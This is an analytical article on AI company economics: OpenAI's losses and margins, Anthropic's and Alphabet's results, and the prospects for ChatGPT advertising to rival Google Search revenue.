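OpenAI spent more on research than it earned in revenue in both years. Even if ChatGPT had cost nothing to run in 2025 and OpenAI had spent nothing on marketing or administration, the company would have lost $6 billion. More than half of the research spending, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, which rents computing power to OpenAI.

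Most headlines instead used a net loss of $38.5 billion. That figure is a poor guide to the business because one accounting item raises it and another lowers it. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a more conventional company in 2025, and investors held rights to convert their stakes into shares. When the estimated value of those rights rose, accounting rules required OpenAI to record the increase as a loss of $41.55 billion, although it paid out no money. Including that item, the full net loss was $60.35 billion. The accounts assign $21.82 billion of it to other owners of parts of the group, which leaves $38.5 billion.

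Without the conversion charge, the whole group would have lost $18.8 billion (60.35 − 41.55). TechSpot gives a figure "closer to $8 billion" and says it better reflects OpenAI's underlying operations. That can't be right for the whole group, because its operating loss was $20.92 billion and never included the charge. The operating loss is therefore the best of these figures to use.

### Four gross margins for the same year

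OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 could be 66% or 12%, depending on how it accounts for the computing used by free users. This computing can be seen as a direct cost of running ChatGPT, which gives 12%, or as a marketing cost, because free service attracts future subscribers. Gross margin excludes marketing costs, so the second view gives 66%.

| What counts as a direct cost | Cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
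| Computing for paying customers only | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Cost of revenue in the audited accounts | $7.5 billion | 43% |
| Computing for all customers, paying or not | $8.4 billion | 36% |
| Audited cost of revenue plus $4 billion for free users | $11.5 billion | 12% |

The first row corresponds to OpenAI's own "compute margin," which counts only the cost of running models for paying users (Fortune, 2025). The last row applies only if the audited cost of revenue excludes all computing for free users.

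OpenAI's cost of revenue may well exclude computing for free users. Sevilla and colleagues suspected that OpenAI counts this computing as sales and marketing, because that expense had grown so quickly in early 2025. The audited totals are consistent with this. OpenAI reportedly gave Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or $2.6 billion, in 2025. Adding the $4.5 billion cost of serving paying customers gives $7.1 billion. That leaves only $0.4 billion of the $7.5 billion cost of revenue, too little to include the $4 billion for free users.

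However, only $527 million of the sales and marketing costs went to Microsoft. If those costs include the $4 billion, OpenAI must have bought most of that computing from other suppliers. That would be surprising, because Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's computing.

People have long disagreed about whether running the models makes money, because they use different margins. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI was profitable on inference. Zitron replied in *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, published in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, that nothing in the company's figures suggested this. All four margins in the table are positive, so on computing costs alone Altman has the better case. But the lowest leaves about $1.6 billion for everything else, and ordinary administrative costs alone would use up nearly all of that.

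### Losses in 2026

OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $10.1 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter. Its loss per dollar of revenue therefore fell from about $1.50 to $1.09, as Dina reported from documents seen by the Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI's adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion. It therefore added $1.24 of cost for each new dollar of revenue.

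The adjusted figures also exclude $2.6 billion in employee stock pay for the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report on the same documents. Including it raises the loss to about $13.5 billion. Stock pay costs OpenAI no cash, but it gives employees part of the company that would otherwise belong to investors.

Sevilla and colleagues put stock pay for 2025 at $6 billion. Excluding it in the same way leaves an operating loss of about $14.9 billion for that year, or $1.14 per dollar of revenue. On this rough comparison, the third quarter of 2026 was only slightly better than the 2025 average, and the second quarter was much worse.

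Free users account for a small part of OpenAI's third-quarter loss. Their computing costs $6.7 billion a year, or about $1.7 billion a quarter. Without them, OpenAI would still have lost around $9 billion that quarter, and probably more, because it would also have lost the ad revenue and many future subscribers. Even if free users cost twice as much to serve, they would account for less than a third of the loss.

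OpenAI hopes to become profitable by 2030, according to TechSpot. Sacra cites a Financial Times report that the company projected a total cash shortfall of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030.

### $50 billion or $70 billion

On September 29, 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times put it at nearly $50 billion. Some coverage treated the difference of roughly $20 billion as money OpenAI had claimed but didn't have.

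Most of the difference comes from how a company counts sales made through a partner. Suppose a business buys $100 of AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps, say, $20. Anthropic would record $100 in revenue and $20 in costs, while OpenAI, on certain partner sales, would record $80 in revenue. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. Mills later explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

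Accounts differ on where the figure came from. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated it to investors, while a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to one investor's estimate, made after Friar said the run rate had grown 70% in three months. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) sets out the sequence of events. Bloomberg also reported on October 9 that OpenAI expected to reach a $70 billion run rate by the end of the year. That is a forecast of growth and, as far as the report shows, does not involve a restatement.

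By OpenAI's own method, its run rate at the end of September was $50 billion. This is higher than the $40 billion you get by multiplying the quarter's $10 billion in revenue by four, because sales were much higher in September than in July.

The dispute hardly matters for consumer AI because it concerns sales to businesses through cloud providers, and consumers don't buy ChatGPT Plus that way. It doesn't change OpenAI's losses either, since restating the $100 sale adds $20 to both revenue and costs.

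### Whether each model pays for itself

Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have both argued that their companies' underlying businesses are profitable despite the overall losses. On this view, each model earns back its development cost, and the company loses money only because it is already developing a much more expensive successor.

A hypothetical example shows that the argument is coherent. Suppose each new model costs a company three times as much to develop as the last, and each earns 1.5 times its development cost in the following year, after subtracting the cost of running it.

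| Year | Earned by last year's model | Spent on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1 billion | –$1 billion |
| 2 | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | –$1.5 billion |
| 3 | $4.5 billion | $9 billion | –$4.5 billion |
| 4 | $13.5 billion | $27 billion | –$13.5 billion |

Every model makes a 50% return, yet the losses keep growing. If the company had held its spending at $9 billion in the fourth year, it would have made a profit of $4.5 billion. In general,

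company's result = (*r* − *g*) × last year's development spending

where *r* is what a model earns per dollar of development and *g* is the growth in development spending (3 in the example). The claim that models pay for themselves means that *r* is above 1. For the company to make a profit, *r* also has to be above *g*.

Sevilla and colleagues tested the first condition on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August 7 to December 11, 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish figures for individual models, so they used all of the company's revenue from those four months, about $6 billion. Running the models cost about $4 billion, including for free users, leaving a gross profit of roughly $2 billion, or 30%. After staff ($1 billion), marketing ($0.5 billion) and administration ($0.2 billion), OpenAI about broke even before paying Microsoft its share of revenue, and made a loss after.

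The figure for development costs includes only the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research from April, when it released its previous major model, to August, when it released GPT-5. On that basis, GPT-5 earned back around 40 cents per dollar of development spending.

The estimate was published in January 2026 and revised in March, before the audited accounts came out. It used $15 billion for 2025 research spending, but the actual figure was $19.18 billion. If the same proportion of that spending fell between April and August, GPT-5 cost about $6.7 billion to develop and earned back only 30 cents per dollar of that cost. The most generous margin, which ignores free users, would raise that only to about 60 cents.

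The estimate is weakest in how it matches research spending to models. Some of the $6.7 billion went to failed experiments or to work that improved later models, and the estimate leaves out the work on GPT-5 done in 2024. Four months is also a short time to sell a model, and one sold for a year could have earned three times as much. But OpenAI couldn't simply keep selling GPT-5, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

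Comparing whole years avoids some of these problems. To earn back its 2025 research spending in 2026, OpenAI would need $19.2 billion of gross profit on projected revenue of about $35 billion, a margin of 55%. If it spends the projected $14.1 billion on inference, it will have about $21 billion left before paying Microsoft's share or the staff who run the service. By this lenient test, *r* would be about 1.1, and the argument would barely hold in 2026 after failing for GPT-5.

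It would still not make OpenAI profitable. Research spending grew 2.5-fold in 2025, and with an *r* of 1.1, the company could make money only if that spending hardly grew. A company could stop increasing its research budget if customers would stay with its existing models. GPT-5's short time as the leading model suggests that many wouldn't. If so, a large part of the research budget is a cost of keeping customers, and it makes little sense to treat it separately as an investment in growth.

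### Anthropic's profits come mostly from businesses

Anthropic has come much closer to a profit. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.3 billion and adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, a margin of 10% (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash. In the second quarter, it made its first operating profit without adjustments (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*).

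It also reported a net loss of $80 billion for the half-year because its value rose sharply, and with it the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. OpenAI reported a net loss in 2025 for much the same reason.

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic brought in less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it brought in $2.08. Computing costs include research as well as serving customers, so that quarter's revenue covered both. This is a harder test than whether last year's model has earned back its cost.

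The ratio fell to $1.72 in the third quarter. Sacra reports that Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. The company made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion. Its adjusted income was about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%. The adjusted figures leave out stock pay and about $2 billion for matching charitable donations, so the operating loss makes the business itself look less healthy than it was.

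About 85% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses in the spring of 2026, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. Many business customers pay roughly in proportion to how much they use the model, while consumers on a flat $20 plan pay the same regardless of use and free users pay nothing. This gives Anthropic an advantage, but it explains only part of the gap between the two companies, because free users cause so little of OpenAI's loss. OpenAI also spends more than its entire revenue on things other than serving customers.

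Anthropic's margins may not last. It has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and can't cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion, which equals six and a half years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Its customers have made no comparable commitment and can leave, as Kahn (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

### Alphabet: large profits, negative cash flow

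Alphabet made $40.6 billion of operating income in the third quarter of 2026, which is likely more than OpenAI's revenue for the whole year. But Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus its spending on property and equipment, was negative $9.1 billion.

| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $31.2 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Cash from operations | $48.4 billion | $42.3 billion |
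| Spending on property and equipment | $24.0 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | $24.5 billion | –$9.1 billion |

More than 80% of the change came from capital spending. The rest came from lower cash from operations, which fell partly because Alphabet had more money tied up in inventory and unpaid bills. Inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Alphabet hasn't explained the increase, but Rijo points out that the company has begun selling complete systems built on its own AI chips.

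Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, though it was still positive over the past twelve months, at $19.7 billion. A third negative quarter looks likely, because Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion between October and December to meet its plan for the year. That is far more than its operations usually bring in over three months.

Alphabet writes off servers over six years, so if it had spent all of the $51.4 billion on servers, its operating income would be about $2.1 billion lower each quarter until 2032. Any money spent on buildings would make that figure smaller, because buildings last longer. But each further quarter of spending at this pace would add a similar quarterly charge, so after two years the yearly charge would be close to $70 billion higher.

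Alphabet's negative free cash flow shows that even Google can't currently pay for its AI expansion out of the cash its businesses generate. It isn't evidence that Google loses money on AI answers, because Alphabet doesn't disclose how much of the new equipment will serve Search and Gemini and how much it will rent to cloud customers such as Anthropic.

### Which profits come from consumer AI

None of these companies reports a profit or loss for a consumer assistant. Anthropic's results mostly reflect its business customers, and it doesn't break out the cost of serving individuals. Google Services has a margin of about 41%, which shows that Google can put AI answers in front of billions of people and remain very profitable. But most of that profit comes from ads that existed before AI Mode, and the division doesn't carry the full cost of developing Gemini, so the Gemini app could be losing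 several billion dollars a year without outsiders knowing.

Consumer revenue and costs are easiest to estimate for ChatGPT, because it makes up so much of OpenAI's business. In the third quarter, its consumer subscriptions probably brought in between $3 billion and $4.8 billion, and ads about $0.2 billion. OpenAI's projected inference costs average $3.5 billion a quarter for all customers, including businesses. If consumers account for two-thirds of that, serving them costs about $2.4 billion a quarter.

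Consumer ChatGPT therefore probably brings in more than its computing costs, even including the cost of serving free users. The surplus would be between $0.8 billion and $2.6 billion a quarter, before staff, marketing and the commissions Apple and Google take on subscriptions bought in their app stores. It would shrink quickly if OpenAI's inference costs exceeded the projection, which they may have, given how fast its sales grew over the summer.

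That surplus is calculated before research costs. OpenAI develops one family of models for both consumers and businesses, so any split of research costs between them is arbitrary. Research cost $4.8 billion a quarter in 2025. Assigning half of that to the consumer business would subtract $2.4 billion a quarter, which would eliminate the surplus under all but the most optimistic estimate. OpenAI's research spending is almost certainly much higher now.

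## What it would take to match search advertising

At their latest pace, Google's search business brings in $253 billion a year and ChatGPT's ads bring in $3 billion. Search is about 84 times as large, so ChatGPT's ad revenue would have to double a little over six times to match it. It would have to double seven times from its $2 billion pace before the holidays.

Search is also still growing. If ChatGPT's ad revenue doubled every year while Google's search revenue grew 12% a year, as it did in the third quarter, the two would meet in the summer of 2034, at about $600 billion each.

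ChatGPT's ads now bring in about $2.50 per user a year. To match search advertising's current revenue with one billion weekly users, ChatGPT would need to earn $253 a year from every user, or $21 a month, which is slightly more than the price of ChatGPT Plus. It would need $211 a year per user with OpenAI's current 1.2 billion users, and $127 with two billion.

OpenAI suggests maximum bids of $3 to $5 a click. At $4 a click, $3 billion a year pays for 750 million clicks, which means the average weekly user clicks on a ChatGPT ad about once every 19 months. To match search advertising at the same price, that user would have to click about once a week.

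### What people use ChatGPT for

The best evidence on how many of ChatGPT's users are shopping comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists that counted 18 billion messages a week. According to a newsletter post by David Deming, one of the economists, a language model sorted a sample of messages into 24 topics (*ChatGPT really does offer mundane …*, 2025). For each message, the model was also given the ten messages before it, so it could classify "what about the blue one?" as a question about a sofa.

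Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up 28.3% of messages, and writing made up 28.1%. Requests for information, which Deming calls the closest substitute for web search, made up another 21.3%. These include questions about products a person could buy, which were only 2.1% of all messages.

That count is narrow because it leaves out some questions that are valuable to advertisers. Someone who asks how to stop a tap from leaking would be counted under how-to advice, but a plumber would pay to reach them. A bank might also pay a lot to reach someone asking about mortgages, even if the question is not about a product in the ordinary sense.

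Profound, which sells companies tools for tracking their brands in AI answers, reports a much higher figure in *Commercial conversations in ChatGPT more than doubled in a year*. It classified 7.5 million ChatGPT conversations in American English and found that the share with commercial intent rose from 13.9% in June 2025 to 19.2% in June 2026. The share was 59% for conversations about cars and 56% for travel, but 6% for education.

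Profound's estimate that people have 28 billion commercial conversations a year looks unreliable, and the company has an interest in a high number. It estimated that ChatGPT had 1.75 billion conversations a week in June 2025, with about three turns in each. That comes to between five and six billion messages a week, but OpenAI's data showed 18 billion a week in July. Either the people in Profound's sample use ChatGPT much less than average, or Profound divides their chats up differently. The sample also leaves out most of the world.

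The rise in the share is more believable than the level because Profound used the same method throughout. But the share stayed around 14% to 15% until late 2025, apart from spikes before Black Friday and Christmas, and most of the increase came in the last three months. Another year of data would show whether the increase lasts.

OpenAI's newer figures are less helpful. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the share of messages that were personal rather than work-related had risen steadily through December 2025, which should suit advertisers. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) named multimedia as the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages, but gave no separate share for shopping. Someone using ChatGPT to make a birthday card for a friend isn't obviously looking to buy anything.

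### Where the factor of 84 comes from

Probably between 2% and 19% of messages matter to advertisers. If we assume 10%, which is little better than a guess, the gap with search splits into three parts.

| | Google Search | ChatGPT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches or messages a year | 5.6 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 3.5 times |
| Share with commercial intent | 20% | 10% | 2 times |
| Ad revenue per commercial search or message | 22.5 cents | 1.9 cents | 12 times |
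| Ad revenue a year | $253 billion | $3 billion | 84 times |

The ChatGPT volume assumes that 1.2 billion people each send 26 messages a week, the average per user in July 2025. The Google figure of 5.6 trillion searches assumes that revenue stays at 4.5 cents a search. Ross Sandler of Barclays cited the 20% commercial share on Alphabet's earnings call.

The last gap, a factor of 12, combines ad load, click rate and price. Price is probably the smallest part, since $3 to $5 a click is respectable for a search ad. The shortfall is mostly in clicks. At $4 a click, ChatGPT gets one click for about every 210 commercial messages, while Google would need one for every 18 commercial searches to earn what it does.

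### Three scenarios

The next table multiplies the same inputs for three possible futures. None has a date, because setting one would also require guessing a growth rate.

| Input | December 2026 | Slow | Strong | Parity | Parity revenue if this input stays at its 2026 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.2 billion | 1.5 billion | 2 billion | 2.5 billion | $122 billion |
| Messages per user per week | 26 | 26 | 28 | 30 | $220 billion |
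| Share with commercial intent | 10% | 12% | 15% | 20% | $127 billion |
| Ads per 100 commercial messages | 26 | 30 | 60 | 100 | $66 billion |
| Click rate | 1.8% | 2% | 3% | 6.5% | $70 billion |
| Price per click | $4 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $203 billion |
| **Ad revenue a year** | **$3 billion** | **$4.4 billion** | **$31 billion** | **$253 billion** | |
| Per weekly user | $2.50 | $2.90 | $16 | $101 | |

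The ad load for 2026 comes from *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a test by SE Ranking, which makes search marketing software. The 1.8% click rate was chosen to make the total $3 billion, but it is at least consistent with ChatGPT's ad prices.

Other combinations would also fit today's revenue. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, found ads on about 13% of more than 400,000 responses, and on 6.7% of those about games. If the 13% rate held for everyday use, ChatGPT would be showing five times as many ads as the table assumes and earning about $14 per thousand ads. Its click rate would be under 0.4%, and even more of the gap would come from people ignoring ads. But Robinson works for the marketing vendor Evertune, which chose the prompt categories, and not every user can see ads.

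Revenue is the product of these inputs, so a 10% rise in any of them raises revenue by 10%, but some have further to rise than others. Ad load and click rate each have to rise almost fourfold to match search, and together they account for nearly four of the roughly six doublings in revenue needed. If either stays at its current level, revenue reaches only about $70 billion, even if every other input matches search.

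It is hard for OpenAI to raise both of these inputs, because the easiest conversations to advertise in already carry ads. A higher ad load means putting ads in conversations where fewer people will click. SE Ranking found that about one ad in seven was off topic, even with ads on only a quarter of commercial prompts. The off-topic share was 4% in travel, but more than half in relationships and in news and politics. For example, a request for dating apps suited to serious relationships brought up an ad for a clothing shop.

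The strong scenario would require ad load to more than double and the click rate to rise by two-thirds. Better ad matching could achieve this. ChatGPT's ad system is ten months old, and a company with this many users can run many tests. The parity scenario would require something closer to a different product, with an ad on every commercial message and about one in fifteen readers clicking it.

### How fast Google and Facebook grew

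ChatGPT's ads have had a faster start than Google's or Facebook's did. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, compared the companies' first years after adjusting for inflation. Google earned $169 million in the year after it launched AdWords, its system for selling search ads, and Facebook earned $80 million in the year after it put ads in its News Feed. Battelle expected OpenAI to earn about $500 million. That now looks too low, because ChatGPT's ads have probably brought in $700 million to $900 million in 2026, four or five times Google's figure.

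A fast start gets ChatGPT's ad revenue to the level where Google's and Facebook's growth slowed. Google's ad revenue first passed $3 billion a year in 2004, and Facebook's in 2011. Google Search then took 21 years to reach $224.5 billion, and Meta's apps together took 14 years to reach $196 billion. Google's ad revenue almost doubled in 2005, but most of its later doublings took three or four years each. If ChatGPT's ad revenue followed Google's path from here, it would match today's search revenue in the late 2040s.

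Google and Facebook also grew in easier conditions. Battelle points out that less than 5% of corporate marketing budgets went to digital advertising in 2001 and about 6% in 2006, when Facebook launched its News Feed. The share is now more than 70%. Google and Facebook took in money that businesses were moving out of newspapers and television. Today Google and Meta receive more than half of digital ad spending, and together with Amazon and Apple they receive 63%.

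OpenAI has an advantage that Google lacked in 2001, because advertisers already know how to bid for clicks, measure sales and manage campaigns online, which Google spent years teaching them. This experience helps explain OpenAI's quick start, but it probably matters less for the later doublings of ad revenue, which depend on how much advertisers have to spend.

### Where the next billion users live

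A larger audience helps less than the user counts suggest, because advertisers pay far more to reach people in rich countries. In the fourth quarter of 2023, the last for which Meta published a breakdown by region, it earned about $68 for each Facebook user in the United States and Canada, $23 in Europe, $5.50 in Asia and the Pacific, and $4.50 in the rest of the world.

In 2023, Meta earned roughly $225 per user in the United States and Canada. To match search advertising with a billion users, ChatGPT would have to earn more than that from its average user worldwide.

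ChatGPT's user numbers have risen fastest, relative to where they started, in Africa and Asia, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), and more than half of ChatGPT's users now write mostly in a language other than English. OpenAI does not publish ad revenue by country.

Suppose, for illustration, that 300 million users in rich countries bring in $50 a year each and 900 million elsewhere bring in $3.50, for a total of $18.2 billion. Adding 800 million users in the poorer group would raise the audience by 67% but revenue by only 15%. The slow scenario uses a lower price per click for this reason. The parity scenario's $5 is optimistic unless poorer countries become much more valuable to advertisers.

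### Forecasts to 2030

OpenAI's own forecast is the boldest, at more than $100 billion in ad revenue in 2030, or about 40% of today's search revenue. This year's ad revenue will likely be about a third of the 2026 target. From that base, it would have to more than triple every year for four years to reach the 2030 forecast.

Matching search advertising would take more ad revenue than OpenAI has planned for. OpenAI forecast $280 billion in total revenue for 2030, including subscriptions and sales to businesses, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*, which cites Bloomberg. Ad revenue equal to Google Search's would be nine-tenths of that total.

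| Forecast | Date | Amount | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for 2026 | Early 2026 | $2.5 billion | $0.7–0.9 billion likely |
| OpenAI, for 2030 | Early 2026 | More than $100 billion | Behind |
| Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI | January 2026 | $2–15 billion a year | Low end reached, as a run rate |
| EMARKETER, all AI chatbots in the US, for 2030 | August 2026 | $5.41 billion | Looks too low |
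| Battelle, if OpenAI grows as Google did, for its fifth year | September 2026 | About $33 billion | Started ahead of it |

The range from Sevilla and colleagues is less independent than it looks, because it relies on OpenAI's own projections of ad revenue per free user. They multiplied those projections by ChatGPT's audience in December 2025, about 900 million weekly users. OpenAI projected $2 per free user for 2026, which gives $1.8 billion, and up to $15 for 2030, which gives $13.5 billion. Sevilla and colleagues assumed no growth in users. With 1.2 billion users, the same method gives $2.4 billion to $18 billion.

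The $15 figure is hard to reconcile with the $100 billion target. At $15 per user, OpenAI would need 6.7 billion free users to reach the target, and Sevilla and colleagues put the number of internet users worldwide at only about six billion. Matching search advertising at that rate would take 17 billion users. The $15 figure and the target presumably come from different rounds of planning, and OpenAI must have become much more optimistic about how much it can earn per user.

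EMARKETER's forecast, by contrast, seems too low. It covers only the United States, and OpenAI doesn't give a US total. But if two-thirds of ChatGPT's $3 billion pace comes from the US, ChatGPT alone already accounts for $2 billion of a market that EMARKETER expects to reach $5.41 billion in 2030. The whole market would then grow by no more than 28% a year, after ChatGPT's part of it had tripled in just over three months. Some of that surge came from Christmas shopping, so the forecast isn't absurd, but it leaves little room for growth.

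Battelle applied Google's early growth to an estimated $500 million first year, which would leave OpenAI $67 billion short of its target. Applying the same multiple to the likelier first-year revenue of $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion gives $46 billion to $59 billion. This is generous, because a business that starts larger usually grows by a smaller multiple. Revenue of $15 billion to $50 billion in 2030 seems more plausible than either $5 billion or $100 billion, and all of these amounts are far below what search earns now.

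### Reasons to think assistants could catch up

OpenAI tells advertisers, on its page *Advertise in ChatGPT*, that people share far more with an assistant than they type into a search box. The data company Similarweb found that 83% of the queries that triggered ads in ChatGPT would not have triggered a Google Shopping ad, according to PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don’t Exist in Traditional Search*. OpenAI may therefore be selling ads on queries that have never earned search engines money. But Google Shopping covers only product listings, so some of those queries could still have triggered an ordinary text ad.

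Knowing more about a customer raises revenue only if it leads to more sales. If ChatGPT used information about people's feet to raise the share of a boot shop's visitors who buy a pair from 3% to 9%, the shop could pay three times as much for each click. That would be worth about one and a half of the six doublings.

So far the evidence points the other way. Kaiser and Schulze found that visitors from search ads were about 45% more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT, though their data covered unpaid links and ended in July 2025, before ChatGPT had ads. Advertisers also can't yet see which conversations triggered their ads, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts*, which makes it hard to improve a campaign. OpenAI could show them more without revealing users' identities.

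Google may also be able to copy this advantage in knowing what people want. AI Mode takes long questions and follow-ups, as ChatGPT does, and can sell to Google's existing advertisers, but it still earns less than ordinary search. If knowing what people want were enough to match search advertising, AI Mode should be the first product to do it.

More advertisers would help too. At the August average of about $50,000 a year per advertiser, OpenAI would need five million of them to match search, and just over 100,000 have tried ChatGPT ads so far. Five million is conceivable, since Meta said in 2020 that it had more than ten million advertisers, most of them small businesses. But small businesses spend little, so OpenAI would probably need many more than five million unless it also attracted large companies' budgets.

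AI assistants could also earn commissions on purchases. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) argued that people increasingly make decisions inside ChatGPT instead of just doing research there, and reported that Friar expected outcome-based pricing to become a revenue source for OpenAI. An assistant that completes a sale can prove to the seller that it earned its fee. But at the 4% commission that Shopify's merchants agreed to, earning $253 billion would require $6.3 trillion of sales, roughly the value of all online retail in the world. Completing purchases is more promising as a way to justify higher ad prices than as a replacement for ads.

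### Reasons to doubt it

Most of what people ask ChatGPT is of no interest to advertisers. The same is true of Google, but Google handles so many searches that the commercial 20% come to more than a trillion a year. On the assumptions above, ChatGPT receives about 160 billion commercial messages a year.

Assistants could close some of the gap as users' habits change. OpenAI says that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. Profound found that commercial conversations per user rose from 0.38 to 0.54 a week over a year. People who start with homework may later ask about holidays and insurance. But doubling both the number of messages and the commercial share would cover only two of the six doublings needed to match search advertising.

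A results page can hold several ads, while a conversation gives the user one answer. Better models may leave even less room for ads by making conversations shorter. In Profound's sample, the average commercial conversation fell from 3.2 turns to 2.4 during the year, and by the end 53% of commercial conversations had only one turn. Profound attributes the decline to models that answer in one reply what used to take several.

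OpenAI has tested showing several advertisers under one answer. A single ad could also be worth more if it is for the thing a person is about to buy. But an advertiser will not pay more for a click than it earns from the customer, so one ad can't fully replace four unless it brings in about as many buyers as the four together.

People who dislike ads in ChatGPT can use Claude or the Gemini app for free without ads. Americans who installed Claude in early 2026 spent 5% less time on ChatGPT over the next month, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*. That drop is small, Claude had only 56 million monthly users in the second quarter, and the figures don't link the drop to ads. Free service without ads also costs the companies money, so they may not offer it forever.

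Of OpenAI's rivals, Google is best able to keep its assistant free of ads, because search profits can pay for Gemini for years. OpenAI therefore has to win ad money from a company that can afford to undercut it. Google also has the default position on most phones and browsers. OpenAI has still built an audience of 1.2 billion without these advantages, and the court order in the search case stops Google from using exclusive deals to shut rivals out. The audience and the order protect OpenAI's access to users, but they don't fix its shortage of ad clicks.

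### New money or search money

Nobody has published a direct measurement of which budgets ChatGPT's ad revenue comes from. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone* said the revenue could come out of budgets for platforms like Google and Meta, but gave no evidence that it had. The Similarweb figure doesn't show where the money comes from because it covers only queries, and a shop can buy ads on an entirely new kind of query with money it used to spend on ads for older kinds.

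Google's accounts can't settle the question because ChatGPT's ads still earn too little, about $0.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of that would otherwise have gone to Google Search, it would explain only 7% of the roughly $2.8 billion that Google missed out on when search growth slowed. Google's price per click also kept rising, which it might not have done if many advertisers had been leaving.

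At this size, much of the money may come from budgets that companies set aside for trying new things. A retailer that spends $50,000 to see whether ads in ChatGPT work doesn't have to cut anything important. It faces a harder choice when it wants to spend $5 million, and by then its finance department will have compared the results with those from search ads.

ChatGPT's ads could not easily match search advertising on new money alone. Advertisers worldwide spend roughly $1.1 trillion a year. If that grew by 6% a year, it would rise by about $500 billion in six and a half years, which is how long ChatGPT's ad revenue would take to reach $253 billion if it doubled annually. OpenAI would have to win half of all that growth. The other source is the 30% of spending that hasn't gone digital, about $330 billion. But much of that pays for television and billboard ads that make brands familiar to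 people who aren't shopping, and a labeled box under a ChatGPT answer is a poor substitute for those ads.

OpenAI would therefore almost certainly have to take a large share of existing digital advertising revenue. Search is the most likely source, because ChatGPT and search engines both sell clicks from people with a question. Matching search would then be easier, since each dollar that moved to OpenAI would also reduce search revenue. If all of ChatGPT's growth came out of Google's current search revenue, each would earn about $128 billion after ChatGPT's revenue had doubled five and a half times, instead of almost six and a half.
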